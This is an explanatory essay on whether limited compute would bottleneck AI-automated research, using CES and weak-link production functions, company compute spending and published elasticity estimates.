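Researchers on a team with few chips can think longer about each experiment, stop unpromising runs early, or get more out of results they already have. Their labour then replaces some of the extra compute the team would have used. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. Economists have a more general formula, in which inputs can partly replace each other.

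### From Amdahl's law to Cobb–Douglas

The formula is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With two inputs it is

Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is research labour, whether human or AI, and K is research compute. It is convenient to measure each as a multiple of its present level, so that all three equal 1 today. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much labour matters at the start: 1% more labour makes progress about α% faster. The exponent ρ, which is at most 1, determines how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. It also fixes the elasticity of substitution:

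σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The elasticity, σ, describes how a company responds to prices. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a company that wants the most progress for its money will raise its ratio of labour to compute by about σ%.

At ρ = −1, σ is 1/2 and the function becomes

Y = 1 / (α/L + (1 − α)/K)

If compute stays at 1 and labour rises to s, this equals 1/((1 − α) + α/s), which is Amdahl's law with α in place of p.

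As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ falls to 0 and the scarcer input alone determines output. Suppose labour is scarcer. Taking L outside the brackets gives Y = L[α + (1 − α)(K/L)^ρ]^(1/ρ). The term with K/L approaches 0, α^(1/ρ) approaches 1, and Y approaches L. This is the rule that a team can't finish more experiments than its slowest stage can handle.

As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1. For small ρ, L^ρ is about 1 + ρ ln L, and the logarithm of Y works out to α ln L + (1 − α) ln K. So

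Y = L^α × K^(1 − α)

which is the Cobb–Douglas function that Kwa used to estimate uplift at Anthropic. Above ρ = 0 the inputs are substitutes, and neither is essential. At ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, a company with no research compute at all would still progress at a quarter of its old pace, which is hard to believe.

Now let labour grow without limit while compute stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and only the compute term remains:

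ceiling = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling for several values of ρ, with α set to 0.5. The table adds the pace at three levels of labour short of the limit.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (slowest stage) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
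| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | None |

The −0.4 comes from an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, all for work other than AI research.

Cobb–Douglas has no ceiling, but progress speeds up much less than labour grows. Ten times the labour makes progress 3.2 times as fast, and a hundredfold speedup would take 10,000 times the labour. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is a 32-fold speedup, but reaching even half of that would take about 14,000 times today's labour. For labour increases of less than a hundredfold, whether ρ is −1 or −0.2 affects progress more than whether a ceiling exists.

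The ceiling also depends on the weight α, and the value of 0.5 is only an assumption. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 2.4 if α is 0.3 and 20 if α is 0.7.

### Research as a chain of weak links

Labour and compute are broad categories, and an AI system that excels at one kind of labour may be useless at another, so economists divide the work into many tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this approach to research. In their model, people do each task until it is automated, and machines do it afterwards. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so every task is essential and the ones in shortest supply limit total output. Aghion and colleagues call this a "weak link" production function.

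The economist Michael Kremer built an earlier model of this kind in 1993. He was partly inspired by the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

Automation helps in two ways in this model. Machines do the automated tasks, perhaps far better than people did, and the people who did them can move to the remaining tasks. If a hundred people each do one of a hundred equally important tasks and AI takes over ninety of the tasks, ten people can work on each of the other ten.

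Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at a share β of the tasks. If nobody moves, those tasks drop out of the sum, just as unlimited labour did above, and output rises to

(1/(1 − β))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. If everybody moves, the remaining tasks get 1/(1 − β) times as much labour, and output rises by that factor again. The exponent then becomes 1/(1 − σ).

| Tasks automated | σ = 0, nobody moves | σ = 0, people move | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, people move | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, people move |
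|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

Amdahl's ceilings of 2, 10 and 100 appear both when σ = 0 and people move between tasks, and when σ = 0.5 and nobody moves. This is why Kwa could equate Amdahl's law with σ = 0, while the two-input formula puts it at 0.5. Kwa's researchers can shift their hours to other work, like the five engineers who shared the coding and review, but engineers' spare time doesn't relieve a chip shortage.

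The very large numbers in the table depend on AI being infinitely good and on people being able to do the remaining tasks. If AI did 99% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of people, rather than for free, the 10,000 would shrink to 9.6. If the last 1% needs the judgement of a few senior researchers, moving a thousand junior engineers to it won't help much.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, assumes more realistically that machines and other equipment already take a third of the research budget. He sets σ at 0.5 and lets the laboratory move money to where it does the most good. If the existing machines became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of what the machines do, because equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators does the rest, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

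The gains are much larger when AI also takes over people's tasks. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of those tasks would make research 4 times as fast, and automating 90% would make it 225 times as fast. For a tenfold acceleration, AI has to take over at least roughly half of the human tasks, however productive it is. If it takes over 60%, machines must become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but if it takes over 80%, about 10 times is enough. So once AI is very good at the tasks it does, a company gains more by extending it to new tasks than by improving it at the old ones.

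These results depend on σ being well below 1. Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the equivalent of ρ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimate was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. This supports the weak-link view of research in general, but the study compared teams with different people rather than laboratories with different machines.

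Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, also offers a rough test, asking whether a field took off when one of its important tasks became vastly easier. Inverting the matrix for a single large statistical regression would take him a lifetime by hand, and a computer does it in a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he adds that people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

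The test is weaker evidence against large gains from AI than it seems. Computers took over arithmetic but left nearly everything else to people, so the model would have predicted a modest gain. An AI that could also choose the matrix would remove a different weak link.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what is now called Baumol's cost disease: industries where productivity grows quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those where it grows slowly take up more of it. Farming, for example, became much more productive, and its share of output fell towards zero. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

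The ten-week project was a small example of this. Faster coding shortened the project but not the wait for experiments, so the wait took up a larger share of the total time.

Research budgets behave in the same way when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and a company spends equally on labour and compute, halving the price of labour lets it progress 37% faster on the same budget. If the price falls to a hundredth of its old level, the company uses ten times as much labour per unit of compute but spends a tenth as much on labour as on compute, so labour drops from 50% of the budget to 9%. Halving the price again then speeds up progress by only about 5.5%. With Cobb–Douglas, labour would stay at half the budget, and every halving would speed up progress by 41%.

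According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment peaked at around 4.3% at the end of the 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power became so cheap that people spend a smaller share on it while using far more of it, as a σ below 1 predicts.

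Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI made all of it free and infinitely productive, total output would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less at their preferred value of 0.3. Doing the same for cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy would raise output by about 19% at σ = 0.3. Under the formula, doing it for 95% of all tasks would multiply output by 3.6. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. Nobody changes jobs in these calculations, so they correspond to the columns in which nobody moves.

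Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more tasks.

For that estimate, the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks were automated and when. If automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum for how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which leaves very little support for the 87% figure.

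The cost disease can benefit the people who do the slow tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Charles Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. He thinks this is because they do a lot besides reading scans. Senior researchers at an AI company may likewise become more valuable as agents take over more of the work around them, until agents can do the researchers' work too.

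### What one value of σ leaves out

Ordinary data make it very hard to tell whether there is a ceiling. Forethought says economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. With α at 0.5, doubling labour multiplies output by 1.397 if ρ is −0.2 and by 1.414 if ρ is 0, the Cobb–Douglas case. A study would have to measure output to within about 1% to distinguish the two. Yet if AI increased research labour a millionfold, progress would be 1,000 times as fast under Cobb–Douglas but less than 32 times as fast with ρ at −0.2. Nobody has tested the CES function over that range, and economists use it partly because it is mathematically convenient.

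The value of σ probably also depends on how long people have had to adapt. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, and Cobb–Douglas describes long-run economic growth fairly well. Charles Jones suggested an explanation in 2003. When a factory suddenly gets more workers, they have to share the existing machines, but over the years engineers invent methods that suit the new mix. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, labour and machines can replace each other more easily when companies can change which tasks they automate.

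Forethought argues that AI researchers who think very fast could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so the low short-run σ might hardly matter. That is plausible for changes they can plan by thinking alone. But if they devise a way of doing research with fewer chips, they will still need chips to test whether its conclusions hold for large models.

Better workers may not be equivalent to more workers. Most estimates compare places with more or fewer people of roughly the same ability, whereas AI systems may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a sixfold speedup is above the ceiling of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4, so anyone who believes the guess has to reject either that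 value of ρ or the idea that better workers have the same effect as more workers.

A single σ also makes every pair of tasks equally substitutable. Within one method of research, the stages may all be essential, but a company can often choose between methods. Forethought calls this a "strongest link" case, since only one of the methods has to avoid the shortage of compute. For example, the company could learn from much smaller experiments, or improve the software around a finished model instead of training a new one. Switching methods raises the effective σ only if the method that uses less compute leads to equally good improvements.

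Most of these models also keep the list of tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti treat an invention as a new way of doing an old task, as when a tractor replaces an ox, and they warn that adding a new task can reduce output when every task is essential. But new tools can create new work for people, and something like this seems to happen in science. The economist Bronwyn Hall, in comments on Benjamin Jones's paper, notes that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics while people's share of the important tasks stayed high. At AI companies, supervising agents is already an example of such new work.

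People who accept the weak-link model can still disagree about how soon the last tasks will be automated. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor finds much of Charles Jones's case sensible but expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers. The blogger's forecast is higher mainly because it assumes earlier automation. Knowing the elasticity wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it measures how much an unautomated task holds back the rest, not how long the task will stay unautomated.

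Finally, the formula treats labour and compute as separate inputs, but agents that supply labour use the same chips that experiments need. Better algorithms could reduce the compute that both need, but the formula omits this feedback because it describes research at a single moment.

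## Computing power for experiments

Nobody can work out from theory alone whether a change to a language model will improve it. A new network design may look sound on paper but make training unstable, or help only when the training text changes too. Researchers have to train a model with the change to find out, which takes chips. When researchers work faster, they have more ideas to test, so they compete harder for their company's chips.

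*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a Cobb–Douglas model from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is research labour and K is research compute. If AI triples the labour and research compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.83 times as fast. An extra chip also becomes 1.83 times as valuable, because there is more to test. A company that can buy chips at a steady price would do best to triple its research compute too. This makes it hard to tell how much of a company's acceleration comes from AI and how much from the extra chips.

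Agents need chips as well. Suppose agents do all the research labour, and a company with a fixed stock of research chips uses a share a of them to run agents and the rest for experiments. Progress is then proportional to a^0.55 × (1 − a)^0.45, so it is fastest when the company uses 55% of its research chips to run agents. If agents become ten times cheaper to run, the best split stays the same and progress becomes 3.5 times as fast.

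With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, the company would instead cut the agents' share from 53% to 26%, and progress would become only 2.4 times as fast. Real companies also have human researchers, so they would give agents somewhat smaller shares than these.

### Where the chips go

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. One of the company's reasons, quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

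Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its filing for a stock market listing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that less than a third of this went to serving customers. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference (running finished models for users).

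OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table's OpenAI totals are reported cloud spending from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Company and period | Total compute spending | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
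| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About $5 billion | Most of the rest |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | More than half | Less than a third |

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, even though R&D's share of the company's compute fell. The chips also got better. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for chips and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

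AI companies spend only a small part of their R&D compute budgets on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. They estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest goes to experiments of various sizes, artificial training data, and unreleased models.

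The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. All three percentages are also shares of spending. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

A company short of research compute could get more by taking it from final training runs or from serving users. By these figures, cancelling every final training run in 2024 would have given OpenAI only about 11% more compute for its other R&D. In 2025 it could have doubled its R&D compute by no longer serving users, but it would have lost the revenue that helps pay for the chips. Roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude for the customers of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic may not have been able to reassign it to research.

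### One set of purchases, two answers

The effect of a chip shortage depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* from the spending of four AI companies: DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024).

Their method assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wants to do. When compute gets cheaper relative to labour, the company uses more compute per employee, and σ measures how much more:

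ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

Here w is the wage and c is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of the first logarithm plotted against the second is σ. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate relies on changes within companies over time.

Every one of these quantities required some guesswork:

- **Labour** is the company's total headcount from the data provider PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff.
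- **Wages** come from financial statements for most of DeepMind's years and three of OpenAI's. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports.
- **The price of compute** is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, divided by the number of calculations they can do.
- **Research compute** is one third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates each company used to train its notable models that year. The third comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

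The simple version of the model gives σ = 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. At that value, a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages would lead a company to use about 380 times as much compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The input is now the number of such experiments the company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more of these large experiments.

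The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose a company's staff and wages stay the same while the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the company responds by using 380 times as much research compute. Because it bought so much more compute when the price fell, compute looks like an excellent substitute for labour.

Now suppose the company's largest training run also grew 380-fold. An experiment of that size needs 380 times as much compute as before, and even at the lower price of compute it costs 38 times as much. The company still runs as many of these experiments per employee as it used to. It hasn't replaced any of them with labour despite the higher cost, so σ looks like zero.

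Statistical noise alone doesn't explain the difference. If we use the larger of the two standard errors reported for each estimate, a range of two standard errors runs from about 1.3 to 3.9 in the simple version and reaches only 0.74 in the other. Leaving out 2024, when AI may already have been doing some of the research, did not change the pattern. The result depends on the choice of model, and the data aren't enough to determine which model is right.

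Whitfill and Wu point out that if the simple version were right, adding training compute to the equation should have made no difference, but it made an enormous one. This test is weaker than it sounds, because research compute is always a third of training compute in their data, so the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes. Once the equation includes training compute, only the variation in headcount is left to explain.

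The assumed fixed ratio of one third does no harm if it is wrong by the same factor every year, because the constant absorbs the error. But Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier-scale estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio drifted over the decade. Denain and Wu's later estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs in 2024, although the press report used a broader definition of training.

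Another problem is that an AI company planning a large expansion may bid up wages and buy more compute at the same time. The equation would treat the purchases as a response to the higher wages, even though the planned expansion caused both.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a software intelligence explosion is possible if σ is above 1 and the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find that progress would take off even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

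### The comparison with factories

Without good data on AI research, forecasters have borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, Epoch AI argued, an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

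Tom Davidson, who quotes this argument in his 2025 research note for Forethought, couldn't tell where the tenfold limit came from. He reconstructs it as the ceiling from the CES formula, which at σ = 0.7 and equal weights caps the speedup in progress at about six times. This limits the pace of progress, which is much less restrictive than limiting total improvement. If efficiency now doubles every six months, then at the ceiling of 5.7 times that pace it would grow about 2,700-fold in a year. The real figure would be lower because ideas would get harder to find, but it could still be ten or more.

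Davidson also doubts that factories are a good guide. Besides his point that companies adapt in the long run, he lists ways for AI researchers to get more out of their chips that have no clear equivalent in a washing machine factory. They can run smaller experiments, design better ones, and stop failing ones early. Suppose half of all runs fail, and a careful researcher can recognise them after a fifth of the planned training. Stopping them then saves 40% of the compute, enough for 1.67 times as many experiments. But a company that already stops failing runs early can't make this gain again.

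Better algorithms give a more lasting gain. If models need half as much compute to reach a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that capability. The number of experiments can therefore grow while the number of chips stays fixed, which Davidson thinks undermines the comparison with factories altogether.

A sceptic can answer, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models. Davidson suggests counting experiments that use 1% as much compute as the largest training run:

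E = 100 × C/F

where C is the compute available for experiments and F is the compute used in the largest run. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's other R&D spending in 2024 would have paid for at most about 940 experiments, each costing 1% as much as that year's final runs put together. Better algorithms don't raise this number if the company also uses them to build a more capable frontier model, because the experiments then have to become more capable too.

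One of Davidson's two replies is that researchers may learn to predict the behaviour of large models from smaller and smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu also allow for this. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, the company can run a thousand times as many. Their results stay the same if the ability to extrapolate is fixed, but AI that kept getting better at it would make computing power less of a limit.

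Davidson also replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, as it should have if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips during that time, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments.

The historical argument depends on evidence that progress kept its pace. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill, who have also tried to measure the returns to AI research, note that the available estimates give only an average rate over many years. They consider the evidence for a constant rate quite weak. Growth in the number of researchers could also have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments, unless σ was very close to zero.

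Davidson's last argument is that the ceilings are too low to believe. He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. He bases this judgement on talking to AI researchers and thinking through what such AIs could do, so it won't persuade a sceptic who expects less of them.

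He concludes that ρ in the CES formula is probably between −0.2 and 0, which means σ is between 0.83 and 1. Compute would then slow the early stages of an explosion only slightly, but could stop it after research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. In 2025 he estimated a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would at some point grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without extra hardware.

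### A company with an abacus

One commenter on Davidson's note criticized the CES formula itself, using the example of an AI company with today's researchers whose only computer is a man with an abacus. If the company set both inputs to 1 at this starting point, weighted them equally and took ρ = −0.4 from manufacturing, the formula would predict that a warehouse full of modern chips could make progress at most 5.7 times as fast, which is absurd.

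The formula gives the same kind of absurd result for a company with all of today's chips and a single slow researcher, Bob. It implies that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues could make the company at most 5.7 times as fast.

Davidson answered that nobody in either company would give the inputs equal weight, because Bob's company would have no use for more chips and the company with the abacus would have no use for more researchers. Today's companies spend enormous sums on both, which suggests that neither input is close to useless. This is a fair defence of equal weights today, but it also means that the weights apply only to one moment, so the ceiling depends on which moment the forecaster picks.

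Historical growth in compute and labour is a better test than the abacus. The commenter estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, while research labour has grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. With the lower figure for labour, equal weights today and ρ = −0.4, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have made progress only 0.6% faster. It also implies that a cost-conscious company would have spent 99% of its research budget on compute in 2012 and would spend half on compute now.

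The share spent on compute has risen, but even at ρ = −0.2, the formula implies that it fell from 91% to 50%. Davidson found this historical argument compelling and said that anyone using this form of the model should set ρ above −0.2.

A CES curve in raw compute that fits today's companies can fail badly when extended over eight orders of magnitude, in either direction. This objection is much weaker if the second input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed far less. Davidson guesses that effective research labour has grown about tenfold in a decade. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed flat, ρ = −0.4 implies that their share of the budget should have risen from 28% to 50%, which at least matches the direction of the actual change. Whitfill and Wu also found almost no substitution in this kind of model.

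Davidson thinks the best argument against that version is another thought experiment, though he doesn't consider it decisive. In it, OpenAI's staff think ten times more slowly and are no better than its median employee. If today's staff can only just keep their compute busy with experiments, the slower staff should have no use for extra compute. He expects they would still find uses for it, such as running an automated search over network designs or testing every idea at large scale instead of on small models.

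### Ideas that pay off only in large models

Whether small experiments can replace large ones depends partly on the ideas being tested. An algorithm is scale-dependent if its benefit changes with the amount of training compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses the example of a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. In its hypothetical example, the design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a training run of 10^20 calculations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

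A researcher who tested the new design only at the smaller size would see a 10% gain and might well drop it. If the advantage grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, that factor is about 1.3, and at 10^19 the new design would be worse than the old one. With tests at several small sizes, the researcher could notice the trend and extend it to 10^25. But an error of 10% in the factor compounds over five steps, so the prediction could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 6.4 instead of 4. Some ideas that look good by this method will perform worse than predicted in the large run.

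Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in the history of language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate had put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. They tested important innovations from the period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations contributed less than a further tenfold gain.

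They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extending that trend to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Small models had therefore improved far less than the headline figure suggests, and much of the measured progress in algorithms appeared only in larger training runs.

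This matters for forecasts because many of them depend on the returns to research, usually written r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 1, doubling the inputs doubles efficiency. In the simplest models, AI that does all the research will keep speeding up its own progress if r is above 1, and its progress will slow down if r is below 1. Past growth in training compute made scale-dependent algorithms look better and better after their discovery, which raised the measured r. With a fixed stock of chips, new algorithms wouldn't benefit from such growth.

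Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the correction is small. Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and a second, using better algorithms, with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 calculations to match the second model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To measure the gain relevant to an intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips, the company should instead test the new algorithms with 10^25 calculations. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the relevant gain is 2.5-fold.

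With these invented numbers, r falls by about a quarter. Davidson expects a smaller correction in practice, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and training compute grows little in that time. He asks them to publish the figures needed to check this guess.

His answer applies to measurements inside companies. Public estimates that compare models a decade apart, like the one Gundlach and colleagues examined, could need a much larger correction. Even a modest correction matters if r is close to 1, since cutting an r of 1.2 by a quarter takes it to 0.9.

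### Returns to research when the chips are fixed

Ho and Whitfill find that r is close to 1, and argue that a fixed supply of compute could push its effective value well below 1. They estimate that OpenAI's compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022 and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year.

To combine the two inputs, they need to know how much each contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which gives compute a share of 59%. Adjusting for research staff, shares in the company and other R&D spending raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use the average, 67%, as the weight on compute. In logarithms, the three growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1, so

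r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Both inputs grow in this calculation, but only labour grows if AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Under Cobb–Douglas with these weights, doubling labour then raises total research effort by just 26%, and the effective return to labour is a third of r, or about 0.32. For the effective return to exceed 1, r would have to be above 3.

Counting published papers instead of staff and chips gives central estimates of r above 1 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, but dividing by three also brings them all below 1. If labour and compute are complements, an explosion is even less likely, because fixed compute eventually stops the process however high r is.

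The figures behind this estimate are uncertain. Spending shares equal the true weights only in competitive markets, and the range from 59% to 75% means dividing r by anything from 2.4 to 4. OpenAI also uses ideas from people it doesn't pay. For example, residual connections, which are shortcuts between a network's layers, came to language models from work on images. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would lower the measured growth in inputs and raise r.

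Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data, and propose experiments. In one, a company would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and count the improvements they find. Ordinary records can't isolate the effect of compute, because managers tend to give the most chips to the people and projects they already believe in. If compute has a weight of 67%, a team with a tenth of the usual chips should get about a fifth as much research done. If the team got two thirds as much done, that would be strong evidence that compute matters less than the budget shares suggest.

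A short trial could understate the importance of compute, because teams with few chips could borrow findings from teams with many. It could also overstate that importance, because those with few chips would have little time to develop new ways of working.

Another proposal is to test how well algorithms discovered in small training runs work in large ones. If they usually carry over, AI researchers could do most of their work with little compute, and compute would be less of a bottleneck. The most useful version of this test needs a training run at the frontier, which only a few companies can afford, and they would have to give up some of the compute their own researchers are competing for. Ho and Whitfill also want to separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, because they would think an explosion less likely if most progress came from data.

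## Training time, data collection and new hardware

Even a company with all the chips it wanted for experiments would have to wait for its large training runs to finish. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the length of a leading run at about three months. The length depends on how much arithmetic the run needs and how fast the chips get through it:

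run length = total calculations / (number of chips × calculations per chip per day)

Doubling the number of chips cuts the length of a training run by less than half, because the chips have to exchange results at every step before the next one can start, and adding chips doesn't shorten the exchange. Suppose a run has 250,000 steps of 30 seconds each, with 27 seconds of arithmetic divided among the chips and 3 seconds for exchanging results. The run takes about 87 days. Twice as many chips would cut it to about 48 days and ten times as many to about 16.5, but no number of chips could get it below about 8.7. Real runs gain even less, because the exchange usually takes longer with more chips.

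The company could also put more text into each step and take fewer steps. At first, doubling the text per step roughly halves the number of steps. Past a certain size, though, each step's correction is already about as accurate as it can get, so more text adds little.

If every training run took 100 days and the company trained one model at a time, it would finish three a year. Starting a second run before the first ended would bring releases closer together, but the first model couldn't help design the second. Even with three runs a year, each model could be much better than the last. If algorithms became ten times as efficient every year, each run would bring a 2.2-fold gain at three runs a year, or a 1.2-fold gain at twelve. The yearly gain is tenfold either way, but with longer runs, the AI systems doing the research are more out of date.

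### Trading capability for shorter runs

Companies choose how long their runs last. Forethought, in the analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes the choice as a compromise between finishing early and getting the most out of the money spent on compute. Better algorithms allow a company to do some of both. In their example, runs take two months and training then becomes 30 times as efficient:

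| How the company uses the gain | Length of the run | Gain in effective compute for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| All on a better model | 60 days | 30-fold |
| Some on each | 20 days | 10-fold |
| All on speed | 2 days | None |

Eth and Davidson suggest the middle option, in which the company gives up some capability in each model to get the next one sooner. If every run is a little shorter than the last, training time could in principle shrink towards zero.

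The faster algorithms improve, the more reason a company has to shorten its training runs. Suppose a company wants the best possible model in 90 days. It can start a 90-day run now, or spend 60 days improving its algorithms and then train for 30 days with a third of the compute. The short run produces the better model if the algorithms become more than three times as efficient during the 60 days, which requires their efficiency to double at least every 38 days. At Forethought's estimate of one doubling every six months, the short run would have 42% as much effective compute as the long one. At one doubling a month, it would have a third more.

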